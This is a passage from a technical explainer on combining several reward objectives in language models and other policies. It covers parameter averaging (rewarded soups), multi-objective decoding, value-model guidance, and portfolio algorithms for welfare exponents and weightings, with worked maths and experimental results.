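1. Start from a model that can already follow instructions.
2. Fine-tune one copy of it on each reward, which gives specialists with parameters θ_1, …, θ_n.
3. When a deployer requests weights w, average the specialists' parameters, θ_w = w_1·θ_1 + … + w_n·θ_n, and run the resulting model.

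This approach requires one training run per reward, regardless of how many settings the system offers. The blended model is no larger than a model trained on a single reward.

### Why averaging parameters can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good models can be useless. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from attention layers, which multiply a "query" for one word by a "key" for another. Flipping the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves the product unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically even though each one's query and key matrices are the negatives of the other's, in which case the matrices average to zero.

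Averaging relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers first defined it for a single measure of performance, and Rame and colleagues extend it to several rewards. It holds if, for every reward k and all weights w,

R_k(θ_w) ≥ w_1·R_k(θ_1) + … + w_n·R_k(θ_n),

where R_k(θ) is the average reward k of the model with parameters θ. If two specialists score 8 and 2 for helpfulness, their equal blend must score at least 5. Earlier work found that the property fails between networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies of one model stay close together, which makes the property much more likely to hold, though no theorem guarantees it.

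A blend can also satisfy the condition while performing worse than a model trained directly on the requested weights. If the specialists' returns are (8, 2) and (2, 8), a blend with returns of (5, 5) satisfies the condition, even if direct training on equal weights would reach (7, 7).

### The original experiments

Rame and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, a small language model by today's standards, using LoRA adapters and PPO. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. They compared the soups with models trained separately for each of several weightings, measuring the area that each front left uncovered, so lower scores are better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the comparison models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups scored 1.176 and the comparison models scored 1.186. In image captioning, where the rewards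 were two standard measures of overlap with human captions, both methods scored 0.140, and using the requested weights directly as merging coefficients was close to the best choice.

A simulated humanoid learned to walk from two rewards, one for speed alone and one that also penalised large movements. Training directly on an equal mix of the two rewards did slightly better than the soup. For image generation, with two reward models that score aesthetics, the soups did better than direct training. Some soups beat one of the single-reward models on its own reward, so that model cannot have been optimal.

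These rewards did not conflict much. In the question-answering, film-review and assistant tasks, the reward models all assessed whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. Rame and colleagues found that the soups' advantage shrank as the rewards became less alike. Replacing one captioning measure with a dissimilar one made direct training the better method, and adding a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose made the soups do worse in image generation. Rame and colleagues expect less favourable results for fully opposed rewards. Groups that compete for the same resources are closer to that case than two reward models that both score aesthetics.

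### When the average is the right model

Rame and colleagues also work out when averaging is exact. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖².

The curvature η_i measures how quickly reward i drops as the parameters move away from θ_i. At the maximum of the weighted sum its gradient is zero, so the sum over i of w_i·η_i·(θ − θ_i) is zero. Solving for θ gives

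θ* = (w_1·η_1·θ_1 + … + w_n·η_n·θ_n) / (w_1·η_1 + … + w_n·η_n).

If all the curvatures are equal, they cancel and θ* is the rewarded soup. Otherwise, the correct merging coefficient for each model is proportional to its requested weight times its curvature.

Suppose a model has one parameter, with specialists at 0 and 1 whose objectives have curvatures of 1 and 9, respectively. At equal weights, the best parameter value is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, but averaging the specialists gives 0.5.

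| Requested weights | Best parameter | Average | Weights for which the average is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.96, 0.04) |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.50 | (0.90, 0.10) |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0.96 | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.10, 0.90) | 0.99 | 0.90 | (0.50, 0.50) |

The last column shows the effective setting, meaning the weights for which the observed behaviour would have been optimal. A deployer who asks for equal weights gets a model suited to weights of (0.9, 0.1). If each reward represents a group, group 2 ends up 2.25 below its maximum, whereas the best policy for equal weights would have left it only 0.09 below.

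Every averaged model with a parameter between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, because moving the parameter either way helps one group and hurts the other. The soups cover the whole front and would therefore get a perfect hypervolume, but except at the two ends, the soup produced for a requested weight is not the best policy for that weight.

Plain averaging disadvantages the group with more at stake. Multiplying a group's reward by 9 multiplies its curvature by 9, but the specialist trained on that reward stays the same if we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards therefore shifts in that group's favor, while the averaged model doesn't change. So even if a developer has carefully put two groups' rewards on a common scale, averaging loses some of that information.

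The penalty is the same for every specialist, so it adds the same amount to every curvature and makes the mismatch smaller. If it adds 15 in the example, the curvatures become 16 and 24, and the best coefficient on the second specialist at equal weights falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Averaging should therefore be most faithful when the penalty is strong, which is also when the specialists differ least.

A lookup table like the earlier one for exponents can correct the labels by storing the best merging coefficients for each requested weighting. Rame and colleagues do something similar when they choose coefficients on held-out data. The grid of coefficients may need uneven spacing. In the example, all requests that give reward 2 at least half the weight need coefficients between 0.9 and 1, so steps of 0.1 would leave only two models for those requests.

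Relabelling can't help if the best model isn't a blend of the specialists. For example, a model might have two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 9 for reward 1 and of 9 and 1 for reward 2, and specialists at (0, 0) and (1, 1). At equal weights the best model is (0.9, 0.1), which leaves each reward 0.9 below its maximum. Every blend has equal parameters, and the best of them, (0.5, 0.5), leaves each reward 2.5 below its maximum. Linear mode connectivity still holds, because it only requires each reward to be no more than 5 below its maximum there.

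Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for two rewards, assuming that the parameters affect each reward independently. If each reward drops by Δ at the other's specialist, the best blend falls short of the best weighted return by at most

Δ · (w_1·w_2)²·(M − 1)² / (w_1·w_2·(M − 1)² + M),

where M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any parameter. With Δ = 10 and M = 9, the limit at equal weights is 1.6, exactly the loss in the example. With M = 2 it would be about 0.28. Nobody can easily measure M for a model with billions of parameters, so a developer has to compare a few blends with models trained directly on the same weights.

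### Changing what goes into the average

Personalized Soups, another method from 2023, applies parameter merging to individual tastes. The developer trains a model for each preference, such as short answers or a friendly tone, and merges the ones that a user selects. With ten preferences of two options each, 20 models can serve 1,024 combinations. The method has the same difficulties as rewarded soups, and it combines one user's tastes rather than several people's interests.

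Bone Soups (2025) trains its ingredients on mixtures of the rewards and then solves for the merging coefficients. Suppose a developer trains one ingredient at weights (0.8, 0.2) and another at (0.2, 0.8). To serve a request for (w_1, w_2), the system finds the coefficients c_1 and c_2 for which

c_1·(0.8, 0.2) + c_2·(0.2, 0.8) = (w_1, w_2).

For (0.65, 0.35) they are 0.75 and 0.25.

The one-parameter example shows why this can help. The ingredients would be at 0.69 and 0.97. At equal weights, their average is 0.83, much closer to the best value of 0.90 than the specialists' average of 0.50, and the weighted return falls short by 0.02 instead of 0.80. The effective setting is (0.64, 0.36), still off from the requested equal weights but much closer than (0.9, 0.1).

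The trade-off is worse results for extreme requests. For (1, 0), the coefficients are 4/3 and −1/3, which give a parameter of 0.60 when the best value is 0. A developer who expects such requests would benefit from also keeping the single-reward specialists.

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all three reward pairs, but MAESTRO beat Bone Soups on both dialogue pairs.

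Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, instead change when the specialists are merged. Their method trains the specialists for m steps, averages them, restarts every specialist from the average, and repeats. If m is the full length of training, this is rewarded soups. If m is 1 and the training is plain gradient descent, averaging the specialists' updates is the same as updating on the weighted sum of rewards. In the one-parameter example, merging after every step gives 0.9, compared with 0.5 for merging once at the end.

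The table shows the three approaches' average scores at equal weights on three tasks, each with three rewards. For molecules and DNA, the averages cover only the samples that no other sample from the same model beat on every reward.

| Task | Combined reward | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
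| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Merging once at the end was no worse than training on the combined reward, and merging several times was better than either. But merging several times requires choosing the weights before training starts, so a deployer can't adjust them afterwards. The summaries used the best of seven sets of merging coefficients, so the result doesn't show that coefficients equal to the requested weights would have done as well.

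### Mixing predictions instead of parameters

Multi-objective decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions of the next word. It rests on a formula for the best policy under the usual penalised objective. For reward r_i, that policy is

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β),

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side has to be rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Raise each specialist's formula to the power w_i and multiply the results together. Because the weights add up to one, the starting model π_ref appears exactly once:

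π_1(y | x)^w_1 · … · π_n(y | x)^w_n ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((w_1·r_1 + … + w_n·r_n)/β).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. So if the specialists are optimal, the requested weights are also the correct exponents, regardless of the curvatures.

The specialists must share a starting model and a penalty strength, β. A specialist trained with half the penalty has twice the influence on the combined policy. With β = 0.1 for reward 1 and β = 0.2 for reward 2, a request for equal weights produces the policy for weights of (0.67, 0.33). A developer who tunes β separately for each specialist therefore has to correct the exponents.

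Suppose two specialist models assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) to the same two words. At equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing each by their sum gives (0.6, 0.4). A plain average of the probabilities would give (0.55, 0.45).

If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same result as this rule. That layer produces a score for each word, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Averaging the layer's parameters averages the scores, which multiplies the probabilities. If the earlier layers also differ, parameter averaging gives a different result.

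### Why word-by-word mixing is only approximate

The product rule applies to whole answers. No system can rescale over every possible answer, so in practice systems apply the rule to each token, the short piece of text that a model generates in one step. This ignores whether the specialists will agree on later tokens.

In an example with two-word answers, both specialists give the first words A and B probabilities of 0.5 each. Only one word can follow A. Two words can follow B, and one specialist gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. At equal weights, the weighted product of the specialists' probabilities is 0.5 for the single answer that starts with A and 0.5 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.05, for each answer that starts with B. After rescaling, the whole-answer rule starts with A 83% of the time. The word-by-word rule starts with A only half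 the time, because it chooses the first word without accounting for the 0.01 probability that one of the specialists gives each continuation of B.

If the specialists represent two groups, the word-by-word rule will too often start an answer that has to end by favouring one group. The approximation is exact when the specialists agree on how to continue, and least accurate when their disagreement comes late in the answer.

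Shi and colleagues also choose the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling one. In the example with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the system picks the first word whenever the first specialist's weight is above 0.39. A long answer contains many such choices with different thresholds, so the behaviour can still shift gradually as the weight changes. But for a short classification or a yes-or-no decision, moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.9 might not change the output.

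In tests with LLaMA-2-7B, multi-objective decoding did better than rewarded soups on all three pairings of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three rewards, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Models trained directly on each weighting did better than multi-objective decoding for harmlessness and humour, but generally did worse for summaries.

The specialists must use the same tokens, but their architectures can differ. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. The three models didn't share a starting model and penalty, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover them.

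| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | General reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

The last combination beats the coding model on all four measures. But equal weights give a lower coding score than any of the three models alone, so mixing can lose a skill that every model has to some degree.

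The rule also accepts negative weights. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while rewarded soups produced meaningless text. A system that offers this method should therefore check that requested weights are non-negative before using them.

### Guiding one model with small value models

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, leave the main language model unchanged and train a small value model for each reward. A value model reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward that the finished one will receive. To generate a token, the system

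1. takes the most likely candidates from the main model,
2. has each value model score the answer with each candidate added,
3. forms the weighted sum V = w_1·V_1 + … + w_n·V_n for each candidate,
4. multiplies the candidate's original probability by exp(V/β), rescales, and samples.

Adding a new reward requires training only a new value model. But the value of a partial answer depends on how the answer will continue, so a promising opening gets a low value if the original model usually continues it badly. MAVIS therefore trains each value model in rounds. It generates several continuations from points within an answer, and the value model learns to predict their average reward. The next round generates answers guided by that value model, so the answers are better and the predicted values rise. Most value models in the main tests needed two to four rounds.

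With perfect value models, MAVIS gives exactly the same probabilities as word-by-word mixing of optimal specialists, so it has the same weakness. In the two-word example, each value model rates B highly because its own reward could still be high, and the weighted sum is therefore high even though no single answer satisfies both rewards. MAVIS's practical advantage has to come from learning the values better than PPO learns the specialists.

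Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. MAVIS achieved better trade-offs between objectives than rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding, and matched or exceeded models trained separately for each weighting. A language model also judged the methods' answers with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally. On the 7-billion-parameter model, MAVIS won 67.5% of comparisons with rewarded soups and 56.5% with multi-objective decoding. It won only 35.5% against MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt, although MO-ODPO's answers changed much less when the weights changed.

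The comparison favours MAVIS because Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until its average reward on the test prompts was higher than the baselines'. They did not adjust the baselines in this way, and MAVIS's gains would probably be smaller on new prompts. The judge also compared responses to only 100 prompts, in both orders, so the lead over multi-objective decoding could be due to chance.

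### Letting the system find the weights

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use value models without asking anyone for weights. Their method, RMOD, aims to raise the lowest of the predicted rewards, which corresponds to an exponent of minus infinity. It sets up a contest in which the policy tries to raise the weighted value and an opponent chooses the weights that make it lowest. For any fixed weights, the best policy multiplies the original probabilities by exp(V/β), as in MAVIS. Putting that policy back into the contest leaves a problem in the weights alone: find the w that minimises

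log E[exp((w_1·V_1 + … + w_n·V_n)/β)],

where the average is over continuations from the original model. This function is convex, so gradient steps can find its minimum. RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, scores them with the value models, takes several gradient steps on the weights, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Then it starts again, so the weights can change during an answer.

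Because RMOD keeps a single block, it has the same problem as policies that can't randomise. If the candidates have values of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5), the worst-case weights are equal by symmetry, and RMOD keeps one of the unequal blocks. The exact solution to the contest would randomise and give both groups the same expected value. Later blocks may correct the imbalance, since the value models take all the text so far as input, but no later block can correct an imbalance in the last one.

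β is a poor control for inequality aversion. Son and colleagues report that a strong penalty (high β) gives nearly equal weights and a weak one concentrates them on the worst reward. But under a strong penalty the policy can barely change, so the exact solution puts all the weight on whichever reward the original model serves worst. The nearly equal weights probably arise because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which get smaller as β grows. A deployer who wants intermediate exponents would do better to choose the block with the highest power mean of predicted values. This rule would also select (5, 5) in the example when the exponent is low enough.

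Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model. They measured average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the lower of RMOD's two averages was higher than that of any other method. Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding both did worse than value models with fixed equal weights. In a second test, GPT-4o scored each answer for both qualities, and an answer won if its lower score beat the original model's lower score. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and fixed equal weights won 57.6%, so finding the weights during generation added little there. On a dataset with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights, but the lowest reward fell for both methods as the number of values grew.

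RMOD also requires rewards on a common scale. If one reward model's scores run from −5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 5, RMOD will nearly always prioritize the first, no matter how well the answer serves the people that model represents.

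## Storing a few policies that cover the whole range

A developer can replace the continuous setting with a short list of finished policies that includes a near-best one for every setting. The list can be short because a policy that is best for one setting is usually good for many others. In the opening example, policy A gives two groups returns of (10, 2), B gives (7, 4) and C gives (5, 5). Each is best for some exponents, but a deployer who keeps only A and C loses at most 7% of the achievable power mean at any exponent.

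Let W*(p) be the highest power mean that any available policy reaches at exponent p. A list of policies is an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, it contains a policy whose power mean is at least α·W*(p). (This α is a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated to the alpha of alpha-fairness.) A and C form a 0.93-approximate portfolio. They do worst relative to W*(p) near p = 0.35, where both have a power mean of 5.00 and B reaches 5.36.

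In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a portfolio for any chosen α, under either SER or ESR. The algorithm selects which exponents to optimize for, and it assumes that the developer can find the best policy for any single exponent. Unlike a list of points on the Pareto front, the portfolio gives a range of exponents for which each stored policy is nearly the best.

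### The lowest exponent worth optimising

The algorithm works upwards, so it needs a finite exponent that can stand in for everything below it. Take N groups, let m be the lowest return, and let p be negative. The sum of J_i^p over the groups includes the term m^p, and the other terms are positive, so the average is at least m^p/N. Raising both sides to the power 1/p, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

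W_p ≤ m · N^(1/|p|), and therefore m ≥ N^(−1/|p|) · W_p.

The factor N^(−1/|p|) equals α when |p| = ln N / ln(1/α), so the starting exponent is

p_0 = −ln N / ln(1/α).

For 12 groups and α = 0.9, p_0 is −2.485/0.105, or about −23.6. Under the best policy at p_0, the lowest group return is at least α·W*(p_0). The policy's power mean at any lower exponent is at least that lowest return, and W* is no higher there than at p_0, so this one policy achieves at least α times the optimal welfare at every exponent from minus infinity to p_0.

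### The line search

Above p_0, the algorithm relies on the fact that the power mean of a fixed set of returns never falls as p rises. For A, for example, it goes from 2 at minus infinity to 4.47 at p = 0 and 6 at p = 1. W*(p) therefore never falls either. Now suppose that a policy π satisfies W_a(π) ≥ α·W*(b) for two exponents a < b. For any q between them,

W_q(π) ≥ W_a(π) ≥ α·W*(b) ≥ α·W*(q).

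A single comparison thus covers the whole interval, including exponents that nobody has tried. The algorithm uses it as follows:

1. Find the best policy π for the current exponent p, starting with p_0, and store it. Set a = p and b = 1.
2. If W_a(π) ≥ α·W*(b), then π covers everything up to b, so go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, find the best policy at the midpoint q. If W_a(π) ≥ √α·W*(q), raise a to q, and if not, lower b to q. Return to step 2.
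4. If b is 1, stop. Otherwise make b the current exponent and return to step 1.

With A, B and C and α = 0.85, the search starts at −4.27, where C is best. C's returns are equal, so its power mean is 5 at every exponent. This is below 0.85 × 6 = 5.1, so C doesn't cover everything up to p = 1. The search raises a at the midpoints −1.63, −0.32 and 0.34. At the next midpoint, 0.67, A is best with 5.50. C's 5 is below √0.85 × 5.50 = 5.07, so b drops to 0.67. C passes the test there because 5 is above 0.85 × 5.50 = 4.68. A covers the rest of the range. After six optimisations, the list contains C and A and reaches 0.93, above the requested 0.85.

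### How many policies and optimisations it takes

Whenever a search ends below p = 1, W* has grown by a factor of at least 1/√α since the previous stored exponent. If every reward lies between positive bounds L and U, W* can grow by a factor of at most κ = U/L over the whole range. This leaves room for roughly

2 · ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies, plus one or two for the ends. With κ = 10, that is about 44 policies for α = 0.9 and 7 for α = 0.5. The number of groups doesn't affect this bound.

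The number of groups also has little effect on the number of optimisations. Kim and colleagues prove that each search needs at most about log_2(8κ · ln κ · ln N / ln(1/α)²) midpoints, which is 15 for κ = 10, 12 groups and α = 0.9. With 1,000 groups, the limit would be one or two higher.

There is also a limit on how fast a policy loses value as p moves away from the policy's own exponent. At a higher exponent q, the best policy for p falls short of the optimum by at most (q − p)·κ·ln κ times the highest possible return. For κ = 2, a move of 0.1 loses at most 14% of that return. For κ = 10, the limit for the same move is 230%, so it doesn't rule out any loss. The result mainly supports the practical shortcut of starting training for a new exponent from the policy already found for a nearby one.

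### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated relief agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster. The clusters differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure, and their needs can grow if the agency doesn't meet them in time. A cluster's return is the average of the share of its need that the agency meets and the share of all aid that it receives.

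The second is the public health programme described at the start. It uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-governmental organisation that sends weekly recorded health messages to mothers. The policy chooses which mothers ARMMAN's health workers phone to encourage them to keep listening. The experiment covered 2,100 people over 12 weeks. The third is a version of the earlier taxi task, with four routes on a 6 × 6 grid.

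Kim and colleagues also tested a heuristic that needs less computation, for developers with a fixed budget. It optimises for the exponents p_0 and 1, then repeatedly for the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered, and stores every policy it finds. The table gives the lowest share of the optimum that each portfolio achieves over a grid of exponents. The last column shows the average result of choosing the exponents at random.

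| Domain | Policies | Line search | Optimisations | Heuristic | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Disaster relief | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| Disaster relief | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| ARMMAN | 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 |
| ARMMAN | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| ARMMAN | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.61 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
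| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Two policies were enough to reach 90% of the optimum in disaster relief and 98% in the ARMMAN programme. But in disaster relief, two policies with randomly chosen exponents did nearly as well as the two from the line search. The line search's advantage there became noticeable with four policies, which took 43 optimisations to find.

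The heuristic used one optimisation per policy but stayed at 0.921 in disaster relief even with five policies, probably because it halves intervals of p itself. It starts with policies at p = −23.6 and p = 1, and the next three midpoints can get no closer to 1 than −11.3, −5.1 and −2.1, so five policies leave everything between −2.1 and 1 unexplored. Halving intervals of s = 1/(2 − p), the bounded scale suggested earlier for training on exponents, would put the first midpoint at about p = 0.08.

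The eight-policy taxi portfolio was built for α = 0.9 but reached only 0.87. The guarantee holds only if each optimisation finds the best policy, and Welfare Q-learning, which supplied the taxi policies, doesn't ensure that. If training at exponent b produces a poor policy, the algorithm underestimates W*(b), and the stored policy passes a test that it should fail. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of finding the best policy and to randomness in training. The taxi rewards also break the assumption of positive bounds, since moving earns 0 and an invalid pick-up earns −10.

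In all three domains, the algorithm selected from a finite set of policies prepared in advance. The disaster relief set had 10,000 policies that followed simple priorities, such as helping the poorest clusters first, or mixtures of them. The ARMMAN set had 200, each trained on a different reward function. The results therefore show how well a short list represents a larger collection, and the best policy in that collection may be far from the best possible one. Under SER, a developer with a fixed collection could also skip the search and use a lookup table like the earlier one. The number of optimisations matters when each one requires a new training run.

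The disaster experiment also gives every cluster equal influence, although one has 36 residents and another has 2,782. The population coefficients suggested earlier would correct this, and the line search would still work because power means with fixed coefficients also rise with p. But the starting exponent would fall from −23.6 to about −50, because it would become −ln(1/s)/ln(1/α), where s is the smallest cluster's share of the population.

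### Covering every weighting of a language model's rewards

Several of the same researchers have applied the idea to language models that maximise weighted sums. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, introduce PALM, which returns a list of models containing, for every set of weights w, one whose objective is at least

(1 − ε)·opt(w) − δ.

Here opt(w) is the highest achievable value of the weighted reward minus any penalty for drifting from the starting model. The guarantee allows a proportional loss ε and a fixed loss δ.

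Sets of weights have no single order from low to high, so a line search won't work. PALM relies instead on the fact that a model trained for one set of weights is nearly the best for similar weights. It builds its list in three stages.

Evenly spaced weights cover small weights badly. With steps of 0.1, rounding (0.95, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.1) doubles the second weight. Proportional spacing all the way to zero would need infinitely many points. PALM's hybrid grid uses proportional steps down to a smallest value and then jumps to zero. The program sets one weight to 1, takes the others from the resulting list of values, and rescales them all to add up to 1. With a smallest value of 0.2 and steps of 40%, the list is 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. For two objectives, this puts the first weight at 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.5 and one minus each of these values, which makes 13 distinct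 points.

PALM uses a lazy search, which trains a model at a grid point only if the existing models might not be good enough there, because training at every point would take a lot of compute. This check requires an upper bound on opt(w), the best value any model can achieve at weights w, at points where PALM hasn't trained. For a fixed model, the objective is linear in the weights, so opt(w) is convex. Between two trained points, it therefore can't rise above the straight line that joins their values.

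Suppose training at weights (1, 0) has produced policy A, with a value of 10, and training at (0, 1) has produced policy C, with a value of 5. At equal weights, no policy can score more than 7.5, and A scores 6, or 80% of that limit. A developer who accepts a 20% loss can skip training at equal weights, but one who wants to lose no more than 10% has to train there. That training would find A again, because the limit is higher than the best achievable score. PALM next trains at the weights with the largest possible shortfall, and stops when the possible shortfall is within the developer's tolerance at all weights.

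Later models can make earlier ones redundant, so PALM prunes the set. It repeatedly keeps the model that covers the most uncovered grid points until every point is covered, then drops the remaining models.

The list contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/a))^(d−1)

models, where d is the number of objectives, a is the smallest non-zero value in the grid's list, and μ sets the proportional tolerance (ε is at most 2μ). For μ = 0.05 and a = 0.01, the limit is about 1,100 models for two objectives and 920,000 for three. The limit for exponents doesn't grow with the number of groups, so a designer with many groups has a strong theoretical reason to offer exponents.

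If at most S of the d weights are above zero, PALM can cover each subset of S objectives separately, and for a fixed S the limit grows much more slowly with d. This may work well when the objectives are qualities of an answer, since many users care about only a few. When the objectives represent groups of people, such a weighting gives most groups no weight.

In practice the lists were far shorter. Kim and colleagues tested PALM on small language models. They produced the policies with full fine-tuning for mathematics, LoRA adapters for HelpSteer (a dataset of general requests), and multi-objective decoding for the other two tasks. The table shows the largest list for each task and its worst percentage loss over a sample of test weights.

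| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Optimisations | Models kept | Worst loss, PALM | Even spacing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

PALM's lists were the best in every row, but PALM optimised more models than it kept, while the other two methods did not. In a fairer comparison, an evenly spaced grid with the same search and pruning had a worst loss of 9.8% on HelpSteer, down from 14.6% without them. The search and pruning therefore account for much of PALM's advantage, and its hybrid grid accounts for the rest.

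These losses are estimates. The mathematics task used only 20 test weightings, so the largest loss measured can easily be smaller than the largest loss across all weightings. Kim and colleagues also tuned the tolerances without enforcing all the conditions in their theorem, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the lists they report. "Best" again means the best that the same training or decoding method achieved.

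HelpSteer's reward model scores 19 qualities, and the experimenters chose four that overlapped little. They then tested the same lists on weightings of all 19. With three models, the worst loss rose only from 14% to 17%, because many of the 19 scores are correlated. The same approach could shorten a list for groups with similar interests, but the developer needs to select any group whose interests differ from everyone else's.

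Evenly spaced weights can waste places on the list on policies that behave almost the same. In the safety task, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the models at (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) gave almost the same answer, that it isn't. PALM chose (0.70, 0.30) instead, and that model answered that people generally consider it wrong.

A list of policies that covers every weighting may not cover every exponent. On the earlier ellipse, p = 0 corresponds to weights of (0.33, 0.67). The policy with returns of (0, 5) reaches 71% of the best weighted sum at those weights, but its geometric mean is zero. A developer who wants to offer exponents should therefore check the power means directly.

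### A short list compared with a continuous setting

The main advantage of a short list is that people can inspect every policy on it. They can run four policies on the same cases, compare each group's returns and test all four for harmful behaviour. With a continuous setting, they can only sample a few values and hope that the behaviour between them is similar.

Storing only a few policies matters most where deployment requires formal validation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, for which United States rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A separate policy for every wearer would be very hard to validate. Their method, PREC, groups users by the movements they rate as good or bad and trains one policy per group. In simulations with 30 artificial users and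 few ratings from each, three or five policies generally gave higher average, worst-off and Nash welfare than one shared policy or a policy for each user. Individual policies did badly because each had too little data. But PREC assigns different policies to different people, which avoids much of the conflict between them. When one policy has to serve everyone, as in disaster relief, the choice of policy still determines who gains and who loses.

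The main disadvantage is that groups' returns can jump when the deployer moves from one policy to the next. With only A and C on the list, the deployer switches between them at about p = 0.35, where both have a power mean of 5.00. A deployer who raises p from 0.34 to 0.36 sees almost no change in welfare, but group 1's return doubles from 5 to 10 and group 2's falls from 5 to 2. If B were available, it would come between A and C.

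The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits the loss of total welfare, not the loss to any one group. Suppose ten groups could each get a return of 10. A policy that gives nine of them 10 and the tenth almost nothing reaches 90% of the best mean, so it satisfies α = 0.9 at p = 1. The guarantee protects individual groups much better at very low exponents, where a portfolio with α = 0.9 has to keep the worst-off group within 10% of the best achievable minimum. A developer should therefore publish each group's returns under every policy on the list, alongside the welfare scores.

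Under SER, randomising can smooth the jumps. Choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives expected returns of (7.5, 3.5). Their power mean at p = 0.35 is 5.25, which is better than either policy alone and close to B's 5.36. Shifting the odds gradually from A to C shifts the expected returns gradually too, and people still have only two policies to inspect. But each run still gives the groups either (10, 2) or (5, 5), so randomising wouldn't help with a single allocation of aid.

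With a continuous setting, behaviour still jumps where the best policy changes abruptly with the weights, as in the earlier two-action example. A continuous setting helps most when many good compromises exist between neighbouring policies and the model has learned to produce them.

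## Testing whether the model follows the requested setting

Only measurement can show whether a model has learned the compromise a deployer requests, and a wrong compromise can look almost right. Suppose two groups' returns lie on the ellipse from the earlier examples, (J_1/10)² + (J_2/5)² = 1. A deployer asks for p = 0, which corresponds to weights of (0.33, 0.67). The model responds as if the weights were (0.42, 0.58), halfway between the requested weights and equal weights.

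| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Geometric mean | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for p = 0 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| What the model delivers | 8.19 | 2.87 | 4.85 | 4.64 |
| Change | +16% | −19% | −3% | −1.5% |

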